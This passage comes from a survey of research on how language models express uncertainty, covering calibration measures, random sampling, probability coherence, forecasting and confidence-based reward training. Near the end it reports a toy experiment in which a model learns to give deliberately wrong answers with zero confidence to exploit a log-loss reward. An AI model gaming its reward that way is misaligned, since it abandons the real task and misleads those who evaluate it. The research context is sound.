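p = Σ S(i) × q(i), summed over all ages i from k − r to k + r

where S(i) is the chance that the person survives from age a to age i, and q(i) is the chance that someone of age i dies at that age. This gives LifeEval the same advantage as the experiments on invented languages. The researchers can compare every stated confidence with an exact probability, instead of waiting to see whether one answer is right.

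With a margin of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%. This is the hard-easy effect again, with the type of question held constant.

| Average on LifeEval | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| True probability of their guesses | 54.2% | 52.8% |
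| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidences that were multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

Both groups guessed ages almost equally well, scoring close to the best possible 56.8%. The chat models were much worse at judging how likely their guesses were to be right. Claude Haiku 3 was the most extreme case, and its confidence hardly changed as the questions got harder.

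Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. An automated judge found strong evidence of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's. But it found almost none for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, and their calibration errors of 0.040 and 0.063 were lower than the 0.085 of GPT-4o, the best chat model, so memorization can't explain the reasoning models' whole advantage. It is unclear whether reasoning explains the rest, because the researchers also asked the chat models to reason briefly, and the two groups differ in more than their ability to reason.

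### Why studies disagree about the best measure

Researchers disagree about which measure of confidence to trust. According to Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better for less common questions, while Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers worked better than stated confidence. Different models and questions could explain some of the disagreement, but Kim and Kang found that which measure does better can change even when the answers stay the same.

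The researchers tested five open models on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. Each model gave an answer and stated its confidence in response to a single prompt. The researchers then measured the answer's token probability, changing only the text before the answer and keeping the answer, its stated confidence and its mark as right or wrong the same. They averaged the probabilities of the answer's tokens so that long answers weren't at a disadvantage.

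| Text before the answer | AUROC of token probability | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", with the answer starting the model's reply | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| The question, with "Answer:" starting the model's reply | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | 0.721 | 0.702 |
| The original prompt, which asks for a guess and a probability | 0.757 | 0.702 |

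Stated confidence appears better at separating right answers from wrong ones with either of the first two prompts, but worse with either of the last two. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the better measure changed between the first prompt and the last, counting only cases where the difference was statistically clear under both.

A likely reason is that token probabilities depend on wording. After a bare question, an assistant may be about to write a full sentence, so the word "Saturn" gets a low probability even if that sentence would have named Saturn. The instruction to give a short guess removes much of the uncertainty about the answer's form. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt.

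A confidence measure that is always low will have a low calibration error on questions the model usually gets wrong, as will one that is always high on easy questions. When a model got fewer than half the questions right, its token probabilities were never better calibrated after the original prompt than after the bare question. When it got more than half right, they were better calibrated after the original prompt in 8 of 10 combinations. A measure can therefore have a low calibration error because it happens to match the difficulty of the test, so Kim and Kang recommend reporting AUROC as well.

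The strictness of marking also had a large effect, but mainly when the prompt contained only the question. The formula for calibration error made little difference. The effect of the prompt also appeared in larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and was weaker in base models.

Reasoning also complicates these measurements because it resolves much of the uncertainty before the model selects an option. In the three models whose token probabilities Michael and colleagues could read, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than those probabilities. But the models had reasoned first, so this result provides little evidence about how well calibrated token probabilities are in direct answers.

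Kim and Kang asked models to state their confidence in answers they were given. Confidence in a correct answer was 0.114 higher on average when the answer used the standard form of a name instead of a listed alternative. Models gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. When a model had answered wrongly, it gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than the other model's wrong answer, although the prompt didn't identify the source of either answer.

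These results make it hard to name one measure as the best. For a system that withholds doubtful answers, it makes sense to test the measure with the exact prompt the system will use, because a token-probability cutoff of 0.6 that works well after one prompt may not work after another.

### Calibration over long text

All these tests use questions with short answers. When a model writes several paragraphs, its own earlier words become part of the context for each new prediction, and small errors can build up. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) studied this in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. They compared the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions as it writes, which measures how uncertain it is, with its average log loss on text written by people. If the model's uncertainty is justified, the two should be equal.

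The earlier example with 70% A and 30% B shows the idea. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an entropy of 0.611 and a log loss of 0.611. A model that gives A 0.9 has an entropy of only 0.325 but a loss of 0.765, so it is overconfident. One that gives A 0.6 has an entropy of 0.673 and a loss of 0.632, so it is underconfident. (A model that always gives 0.5 also passes the test, so passing doesn't mean that its predictions are any good.)

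Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion weights. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. Their log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the text they generated kept rising in entropy and became less coherent.

The cause seems to be the difference between training and use. In pretraining, a model always predicts the next token of a real text. When it generates text, it occasionally picks an odd token and then has to continue from a context unlike anything in its training data, which makes another odd token more likely.

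Larger models are only slightly better calibrated on ordinary prose. In the newer families, the fitted trend implies that a model ten times as large has about 25% less calibration error on articles and stories, and a little over 50% less on code. In the older families, size made almost no difference for prose.

The researchers explain the contrast with a simple model in which writing goes wrong whenever it produces a token that appeared only once in training. This is the same quantity that Kalai and colleagues used to estimate how many facts are missing from training data. If the frequency of the r-th most common token is proportional to 1/r^α, the chance of producing such a token shrinks with the number of training tokens m as

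m^(1/α − 1)

For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly helps. For code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is −1/3, so a thousand times as much data reduces the chance by a factor of ten. The predictions roughly match the measured trends, though three sets of text are too few to confirm the explanation.

Assistants write long, coherent answers. Instruction tuning and lowering the temperature both reduce entropy, but they also raise the log loss on human text. The largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little entropy. Their text is coherent partly because it is less varied than human writing.

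Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off isn't inevitable. Their procedure lowers the probability of tokens that are likely to lead to confused text later, and corrects the entropy without raising the log loss. It requires a separate predictor of future entropy for every candidate token at every position, so nobody could use it in practice. Like the Apple theory, it depends on predicting what the model will generate.

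Entropy calibration concerns a text as a whole, so it can't identify which claims are false. To find false claims, Farquhar and colleagues applied semantic entropy to biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 people with little coverage online. They had software split the biographies into 150 factual claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They used questions because regenerating a sentence could change its subject, for example from a person's family to their job. GPT-4 then answered each question three times. If the new answers disagreed with each other or with the original claim, they treated the claim as suspect. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true.

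## Tests of reasoning about probabilities

Apart from checking a model's confidence in its own answers, researchers ask models about chances in the world, such as the chance of drawing a red marble or of a team winning a match. These tests cover three different abilities. Suppose a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones:

| Ability | Request | Correct behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Draw a marble and name its color | "Red" in 50.25% of answers, "blue" in the rest |
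| Calculating | Give the probability of red | "50.25%" every time |
| Judging from evidence | Give the probability of red for a bag with unknown contents, after three red draws and one blue | A figure that follows from the draws and a reasonable starting belief |

In the last row, someone who initially considered every mix of colors equally likely and put each marble back after drawing it should answer (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%.

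A language model outputs a probability distribution at every step, but this doesn't guarantee that it can sample correctly, calculate probabilities or judge them from evidence. To sample correctly, the model has to give "red" a token probability of 0.5025 at the point where it names the color. It learns this from pretraining only if writers name the colors that often in similar text, and rewarding it for right answers trains it to settle on one answer. Calculating a probability is ordinary arithmetic, and a model that does it well gives the string "50.25%" a token probability close to 1. Judging a probability from evidence also produces a written number. Small transformers can update beliefs almost exactly, but only about sequences like those in their training data, so this doesn't show that a large model can do the same for a question in words.

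### Marbles and coins

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, gave models sentences about drawing a marble from a bag and measured the token probabilities of the two colors. For a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, GPT-4o assigned "red" a probability of 99.7%, even though the prompts for assistant models included an instruction to match their probabilities to the numbers in the text.

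Wagner and Abend's account fits this result if "red" was GPT-4o's best guess. It doesn't fit the results for GPT-4o mini, which often chose the first color in the sentence regardless of the numbers. The color words also mattered, since GPT-4o mini tended to pick the first color when "white" came second but the more numerous color when "white" came first. Earlier studies of coin flips had also found that models favor whichever outcome the prompt mentions first.

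A crude rule that gives 70% to the more numerous color and 30% to the other did better than all 12 models on the marble problems. Its average distance from the correct probabilities was 0.15, compared with 0.30 for the best model, GPT-3.5, and 0.40 for GPT-4o. After instruction tuning, the open models' distributions had only about half the entropy they should have had. The base versions' distributions were less concentrated, but they gave less than 55% of their probability to the two colors, because a sentence about a marble can continue in many other ways.

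### Sampling in newer models

Models released since then are much better at mathematics but no better at sampling. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for random numbers from 15 standard distributions. When asked for one number in each of 1,000 separate requests, 10 of the 11 models failed the statistical test on every distribution.

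A test on 1,000 numbers is strict enough to reject a coin that should give a 1 on 70% of tosses but gives it on 74%. The sizes of the errors are therefore more informative than whether a model failed, and they were large. For the 70% coin, seven of the models were off by 0.29 to 0.32, about as much as a model that always answers 1. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the typical error was about 0.15, compared with 0.25 for a model that always answers 0.5.

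The models did somewhat better when they wrote all 1,000 numbers in one response, with the median model passing 7% of the tests and the best passing 40%. In a single response, the model can compensate for values it has already used because they are in its context. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced digits fairly evenly when its prompt listed all its earlier choices. But it tended not to repeat the digit it had just produced, so the draws weren't independent.

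The bias has practical effects because users usually make separate requests. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write medical quiz questions with the right answer placed at random among A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put it at C 54.6% of the time and at A 4.5% of the time. The researchers also asked for descriptions of people in coats, with the coat colors spread evenly over seven options, and Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green.

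An opponent can exploit such habits. Gu and colleagues had Gemini models act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers on each request. The prompt told the models to choose each server with equal probability, which would limit even an attacker who had watched earlier inspections to a 75% success rate. An attacker who picked the least inspected server would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each of which inspected one of the servers only about once in a thousand requests.

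The models' written reasoning described the target distributions correctly, so they fail at choosing the sample. Post-training seems to be a large part of the cause. When asked for a random digit without any reasoning, the base version of Qwen3-8B gave each digit a probability between 5% and 14%, while the post-trained version gave two digits a combined 97%. Raising the temperature did not fix the problem, partly because it flattens the model's preferences without correcting them.

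*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of tasks, 448 in all, such as simulating the number of faulty parts in an inspection, predicting the output of a program that uses random numbers, or shuffling a short list. Each model answered each task 100 times and failed the task only if a correct generator would almost never produce such answers. An ordinary random number generator passes every task.

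| Model | Tasks passed with 2 answers | Tasks passed with 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 94.9% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.8% | 4.7% |

One or two answers almost always look reasonable, so a user who asks once won't notice a problem. Step-by-step reasoning raised the scores of the four models tested with it by only 0 to 3.5 percentage points. Diffusion didn't help either, as the diffusion model Mercury 2 failed every shuffling task.

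An easy way to avoid these problems is to have the model call a random number generator. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can convert a random number from an outside source into a sample from a simple distribution. Other methods use only prompting, but *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that its method is not a cryptographically secure source of randomness.

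The failures occur when a model's token probabilities are used to make random choices. They are weak evidence about whether the model can work out or judge a probability, because a model that always answers "red" may still write "50.25%" when asked for the odds.

### Do a model's judgments fit together?

Researchers normally have to wait for the outcome to check a judgment about a future event. But they can check immediately whether several judgments are coherent, meaning that together they follow the rules of probability. If a model gives a 70% probability to rain and 50% to no rain, at least one of the two is wrong.

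Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather. They combined the answers into sums that should be zero, for example

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The sums were often above zero, and they were larger when more terms had a plus sign than a minus sign. People's judgments show the same pattern. Zhu and Griffiths explain it by supposing that a person or model mentally samples N cases and mixes the result with a prior belief centered on 50%. If θ is the underlying probability and β the strength of the prior, the average reported figure is

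(N × θ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, an underlying probability θ is reported as 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the three underlying probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, which are coherent because 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. The reported probabilities are then 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the same sum is 0.10 instead of zero.

Anything else that pulls answers towards the middle would produce a similar pattern, including a tendency to answer "50%" when uncertain. Zhu and Griffiths note that a rival theory based on random noise fits the results about as well. The larger models had smaller errors, but none gave fully coherent probabilities.

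### Potash's test of seven frontier models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran a harder test on models from autumn 2026. It uses the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

Here X is the event and z ranges over the possible states of a hidden variable that affects it. The model has to infer the hidden state from records in the prompt. LawZero plans to penalize inconsistencies of this kind when training its Predictor, and Potash wanted to find out how coherent ordinary models already are.

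In one item, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The prompt states how common careful sources are, how often such claims are true, and how each source has done in the past. One source, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that the plant will stay open. The correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. If it is careful, the plant closes with probability 0.114, and if it is careless, with probability 0.374. The overall probability is therefore

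0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these five probabilities in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't adjust one to fit another. Suppose a model answered 0.40 to the direct question but got the other four exactly right. Potash measures the gap, or residual, in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.307/0.693) = −0.405 + 0.814 = 0.41

On this scale, a change from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, each 0.1 of residual corresponds to roughly 2.5 percentage points.

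A residual can come from unstable answers or from judgments that really conflict. To distinguish them, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. If the residuals for one item are 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, they average zero, so averaging over several wordings would remove most of the problem. It wouldn't help if the residuals were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. The persistent part is an estimate of what would remain after averaging over many wordings. It is calculated by squaring each item's average residual, subtracting the part due to noise (the variance between wordings divided by three), averaging over the items, and taking the square root.

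| Model | Mean residual | Persistent part | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

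The two most coherent models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but GLM's answers mostly scatter as the wording changes, while Gemini's conflict in every wording. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few. Its persistent part can exceed its mean residual because squaring gives those few items more weight. The persistent part was clearly above zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. For the others, the sample of 57 reworded items was too small to tell, and Opus's true figure could be as high as 0.14.

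Every model did well when the item was a short calculation with all the numbers stated. Mean residuals on such questions about news sources and machine faults were at most 0.055. Another set tested cause and effect with a table of 500 batteries. Of the batteries on a slow charger, 59.8% kept most of their capacity, but technicians had used slow charging mainly on batteries from the newer production line, which were better anyway. If all 500 had charged slowly, the figure would be

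0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781 = 0.526

where 0.442 and 0.558 are the shares from the older and newer lines. The models almost always made this correction. DeepSeek and GLM each failed to make it once, on another item of the same type, where they gave the uncorrected rate.

The largest residuals came from claims that are true only if several linked statements are all true. When the prompt described how reliable the sources were in words such as "usually", Gemini's mean residual on these claims was 0.64 and Haiku's was 0.80. The same two models had residuals of only 0.08 and 0.11 on machine faults described in words, so words alone were not the main difficulty. Haiku also had a residual of 0.38 on the linked claims when every number was given.

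More reasoning did not make the answers more coherent. The two best models used the fewest tokens, but the models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within each model. Wordings that produced more reasoning led to answers that were neither more nor less coherent. All seven models did some reasoning, so these comparisons don't measure whether some reasoning is better than none.

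### Incoherence as a warning sign

A model's probabilities can be coherent without being accurate. A model that answered 0.5 to every question in Potash's test would have a residual of zero on any item with two hidden states, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The correct answers were known, so Potash could check how closely coherence and accuracy were related.

Within each model, items with larger residuals also had larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Answers with residuals above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of answers with residuals below 0.1. Part of this relationship is guaranteed, because two estimates of one quantity that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. This makes the residual useful for detecting errors, since anyone can compute it without an answer key.

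Users can't tell from a gap between a model's two estimates which one to believe. When the estimates were far apart, the one built from the hidden states was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. A fixed correction wouldn't work either, because for most models the direction of the error varied from item to item.

### When yes and no don't add up

Potash's models passed simpler checks. Their probabilities for an event and its opposite, or for all the possible hidden states, typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. Models do worse on this when the prompt gives them little to calculate with. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) described 60 everyday situations, such as a student who has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar. They asked models for the probability of success in one conversation and of failure in another.

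The skew score is P(success) − (100 − P(failure)), in percentage points. Of 16 models, 14 had a positive skew, ranging from 4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 16.6 for GLM-4.7 Flash. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had skews of −5.1 and −7.7. When the description stated the probability, as in a program that admits 25% of applicants, the skew was zero for every model.

Cho and Koshiyama interpret positive skew as optimism, but the formula doesn't support this because it simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which stays the same if the two answers are exchanged. In a smaller run, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave average probabilities of 49.8% for success and 56.4% for failure, so its skew was positive even though its estimate for failure was higher. The score measures whether a model overstates the probability of whichever outcome the question names, which is still a problem for anyone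 who asks about only one outcome.

Post-training can shift this bias in either direction. It moved Llama 3.1 70B's skew from −3.1 to 12.2 and Qwen3-14B's from 16.1 to −0.1.

Cho and Koshiyama also tested five models on two more rules. The first is that "A and B" can't be more likely than A alone, which the models violated in 0% to 10% of cases. The second is that stronger evidence for an outcome should raise its probability. The models' estimates moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of the English comparisons, and in up to 47% in other languages. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that a one-step rule is easier to learn than consistent updating over several steps. Breaking the first rule is also a well-known error in psychology, so training text contains many warnings about it. Some of the wrong-way estimates may be the kind of noise Potash separated out, since a small random change can reverse the order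 of two close estimates.

### Everyday inferences

Many probability judgments have no correct answer to check against. If there was an accident on the highway, traffic was probably worse than usual, but nobody can calculate the exact probability. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate the likelihood of 210 such inferences on a scale from 0 to 100, with 25 to 30 people rating each one. They also asked eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, for 30 ratings of each inference.

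The models agreed with people about inferences that were very likely or very unlikely. For those in between, the models mostly gave high or low ratings. A second group of people reproduced the first group's average ratings almost exactly (a rank correlation of 0.98), so carelessness alone does not explain the human ratings in the middle.

The models' ratings also varied much less than the human ones. This is less of a concern, because the human ratings came from different people with different experience of traffic. One person who answered 30 times might be as consistent as a model. The small spread does matter to researchers who use repeated answers from one model as a substitute for a survey. For individual judgments, it matters more that the models avoided middle ratings, but popular opinion can be wrong too, so the experiment can't establish whose ratings are better.

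### When a common answer beats the right one

Token probabilities can affect a model's answers even when the question has nothing to do with chance. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues showed this in the 2024 paper "Embers of Autoregression". Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, summarize its main results for GPT-4:

| Task | Common answer | Rare answer |
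|---|---|---|
| Count the letters in a list | 97% right when the answer is 30 | 17% right when the answer is 29 |
| Decode a message in a simple cipher | 51% right when the message is a likely sentence | 13% right when it is an unlikely string of words |

Counting to 29 is no harder than counting to 30, but people write "30" more often. McCoy and colleagues had predicted from the training objective that this difference would affect models' answers. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given the question is proportional to how common the answer is, times how well it fits the question. Suppose a model's rough count favors 29 over 30 by 5 to 1, but "30" is ten times as common in such contexts. Then 30 is favored by 10 to 5, which gives it a probability of 67%. Combining frequency and fit this way is right for predicting text from uncertain clues. It causes errors in counting because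 the list has only one correct count. If a model counted perfectly, it would have no uncertainty, and the frequency of "30" would not affect its answer.

This explanation suggests that models should do better when they work in small steps, each with little doubt about what comes next. McCoy and colleagues later repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It was much more accurate than the earlier models, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks. Reasoning reduced the influence of frequency but did not remove it, since o1 still did better, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer or the task was a common one. GPT-4's 17% therefore doesn't show how well current models count.

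Ku and colleagues describe a similar benefit for choices between gambles with stated odds. Models that reasoned step by step chose almost perfectly, while models that answered directly sometimes ignored the probabilities.

Word frequency can distort written probabilities too, because a number such as "70%" is also text. This may partly explain why chat models in Michael and colleagues' study of life expectancy nearly always stated confidence in multiples of 5%. Models also favor certain numbers when asked for random ones. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3 answered 42 every time Gu and colleagues asked it for a random number from 1 to 100.

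### Forecasting real events

Forecasts of real events are the cleanest test of a model's explicit event probabilities. The outcome doesn't depend on how anyone words the answer. If the event happens after training ends, the model can't have memorized the result, and people who write the questions beforehand can't know it either. Researchers can also score each forecast with a proper scoring rule and compare it with forecasts from skilled people or a betting market.

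Tests on past events are less reliable. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't reproduce real ignorance of the outcome.

The usual score is the Brier score. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how it splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

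Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. In the earlier example, six of the ten answers were right, so the uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The model that used 90% and 60% had a reliability of 0.025 and a resolution of 0.04, so its score was 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225, as calculated before. The model that always said 60% was perfectly calibrated but had no resolution, so its score was 0.24.

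On ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world questions, early results put superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) ahead of the best models. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives these Brier scores:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 |
| Best model, with access to a crowd's forecast | 0.122 |
| Best model, without it | 0.136 |

The general public scored 0.121, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the likelier outcome 89% on every question would score about 0.096 on average, and one who gave it 86% would score about 0.12. These results are for older models, so they don't show that superforecasters are still ahead.

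*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites a 2025 study in which frontier models were poorly calibrated, giving overconfident forecasts on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Most of the models scored worse than a forecaster who used only the base rate.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Guo, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. Before each match, the models searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and placed an imaginary $100 bet. None had a better Brier score than the betting market.

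The market is a demanding standard because it combines the information of many people who lose money when they are wrong. *Foresight Arena* estimates that even a good forecaster can improve on a busy prediction market's Brier score by only about 0.01 to 0.03. A forecaster with good judgment could therefore fail to beat the market over 104 matches.

The four models chose the same favorite in 92% of matches, yet their betting returns ranged from a loss of 18% to a profit of 10%. The profit isn't evidence of skill, because at roughly even odds, luck alone typically moves the return on 104 equal bets by about 10 percentage points. The models also differed in how often they reported an error of their own after a wrong pick, from 36% to 86% of cases.

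Web search makes the forecasts better but harder to interpret. The share of forecasts that cited the market's odds ranged from 12% to 100% across models. A model that copies the odds will be about as well calibrated as the market. This is an example of Keeling and Street's worry that a model may be imitating a calibrated forecaster. To measure a model's own judgment, researchers would have to hide the odds from it or ask about events for which nobody has published a forecast.

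## Training experiments that change how models handle uncertainty

Ordinary training does not reward a model for stating its uncertainty accurately. Pretraining rewards matching text, and most post-training rewards right answers or responses that people like. Researchers have tried changing the rewards and the training data to see whether models can learn to state their uncertainty more accurately.

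### Why rewarding right answers produces overconfidence

Suppose a model often meets a type of question with two possible answers, A and B, and can't tell which is right in any particular case. A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. After pretraining, the model answers A with probability 0.7. A developer then gives it 1 point for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If the model answers A with probability p, its average reward is

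0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This rises from 0.58 at p = 0.7 to 0.70 at p = 1, so the best strategy is to always give the more likely answer, as with the biased coin.

With the usual penalty for leaving the starting model, equal to some strength λ times the KL divergence between the new and old distributions, training maximizes

0.3 + 0.4p − λ × [p ln(p/0.7) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.3)]

The slope of this expression is zero when

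ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.4/λ

The same calculation for any number of answers makes each new probability proportional to the old one times exp(average reward/λ), the rule that also applies to post-training in general. The penalty limits how far the probabilities move, but they still move towards certainty:

| Penalty strength λ | Probability of answering A | Share of answers that are right |
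|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.700 | 58.0% |
| 1 | 0.777 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.839 | 63.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.945 | 67.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.992 | 69.7% |
| No penalty | 1 | 70.0% |

With λ = 0.2, the model gives A in about 95% of its samples, but A is still right only 70% of the time. The training made the model more accurate and its sampled confidence less calibrated.

Without a penalty, the result depends on how long training lasts. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) approximates a small training update by multiplying each response's probability by exp(η × reward) and rescaling, where η is the step size. If η is 0.1, each update adds about 0.04 to the log-odds of A. Fifty updates therefore have the same effect as training to the optimum with λ = 0.2, and further updates bring the model closer to certainty.

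The distortion is regular enough that raising the temperature can partly reverse it. With λ = 0.2, answers that are right 60%, 70% and 90% of the time end up with probabilities of 0.803, 0.945 and 0.998. A temperature of 3.3 would bring them back to 0.60, 0.70 and 0.87. This may be why Kadavath and colleagues could fix most of an RLHF model's overconfidence with a single temperature, although that model's rewards came from human preferences. With a very weak penalty, all the probabilities are so close to 1 that even 50 samples would rarely show a difference between them.

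### Paying for honest confidence

The model in this example could still be honest by answering A and stating 70% confidence, but a reward for right answers gives it no reason to. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore made the reward depend on the stated confidence too. In their method, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. It earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, minus the squared error of its confidence. The total is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance c of being right, the average reward is

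c² − (q − c)²

The second term penalizes any difference between the stated confidence and the true chance. With c = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 1 gives 0.40 and stating 0.5 gives 0.45. The first term favors the answer that is more likely to be right. If the model states the true chance for whichever answer it gives, its average reward is 0.49 for A and only 0.09 for B. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) reports that Damani and colleagues proved that, for a certain class of proper scoring rules, the reward favors giving the most probable answer with calibrated confidence.

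RLCR doesn't calibrate the probability of the answer itself. The rewards for A and B, 0.49 and 0.09, differ by 0.40, the same as when only right answers earned a reward. With the same penalty, the model would again answer A about 95% of the time. The 70% appears only in the stated confidence, as Wagner and Abend recommend, so anyone who measures the model's confidence by repeated sampling will still find it overconfident.

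Replacing squared error with log loss in the reward can favor deliberately wrong answers. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, scores 0.3 − 0.611 = −0.311 on average. A deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence scores 0, which is higher unless the model has at least a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues observed this on a toy task in which a model had to predict a numbered option. Under the log reward, the model soon gave the invalid option −1 with zero confidence nearly every time, so its calibration was almost perfect but its accuracy was zero. Under the squared-error reward, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an expected calibration error of 0.02.

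*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this difference to squared error being bounded, whereas log loss can grow without limit. That can't be the whole explanation, because deliberately wrong answers can also score higher under a bounded penalty if it has too much weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a version of the reward with weight α on correctness and 1 − α on calibration, which is equivalent to RLCR at α = 0.5. At α = 0.2, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.69 on average, but a deliberately wrong one with zero confidence scores 0.80. Giving calibration more weight to improve it could therefore teach the model to answer wrongly on purpose.

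In forecasting, the question specifies the event to predict, so a model can't improve its score by choosing an answer that is almost certainly wrong. In August 2026, Lightning Rod, a company that trains forecasting models, reported on research with Philip Tetlock and Ville Satopää that compared five scoring rules. Log and squared-error rewards improved the Brier score by similar amounts overall, but through different combinations of lower bias, better information and less noise.

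### Results of confidence rewards

Guo and colleagues trained a model on factual reasoning questions with a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is the RLCR reward in expanded form.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |
| Wrong answers with confidence above 70% | 88.6% | 3.9% |

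A model that stated 36% confidence in every answer would also be well calibrated, but its Brier score would be 0.230. The trained model scored 0.166, and lower is better, so its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Before training, it scored about twice the 0.25 it would have gotten by always stating 50%.

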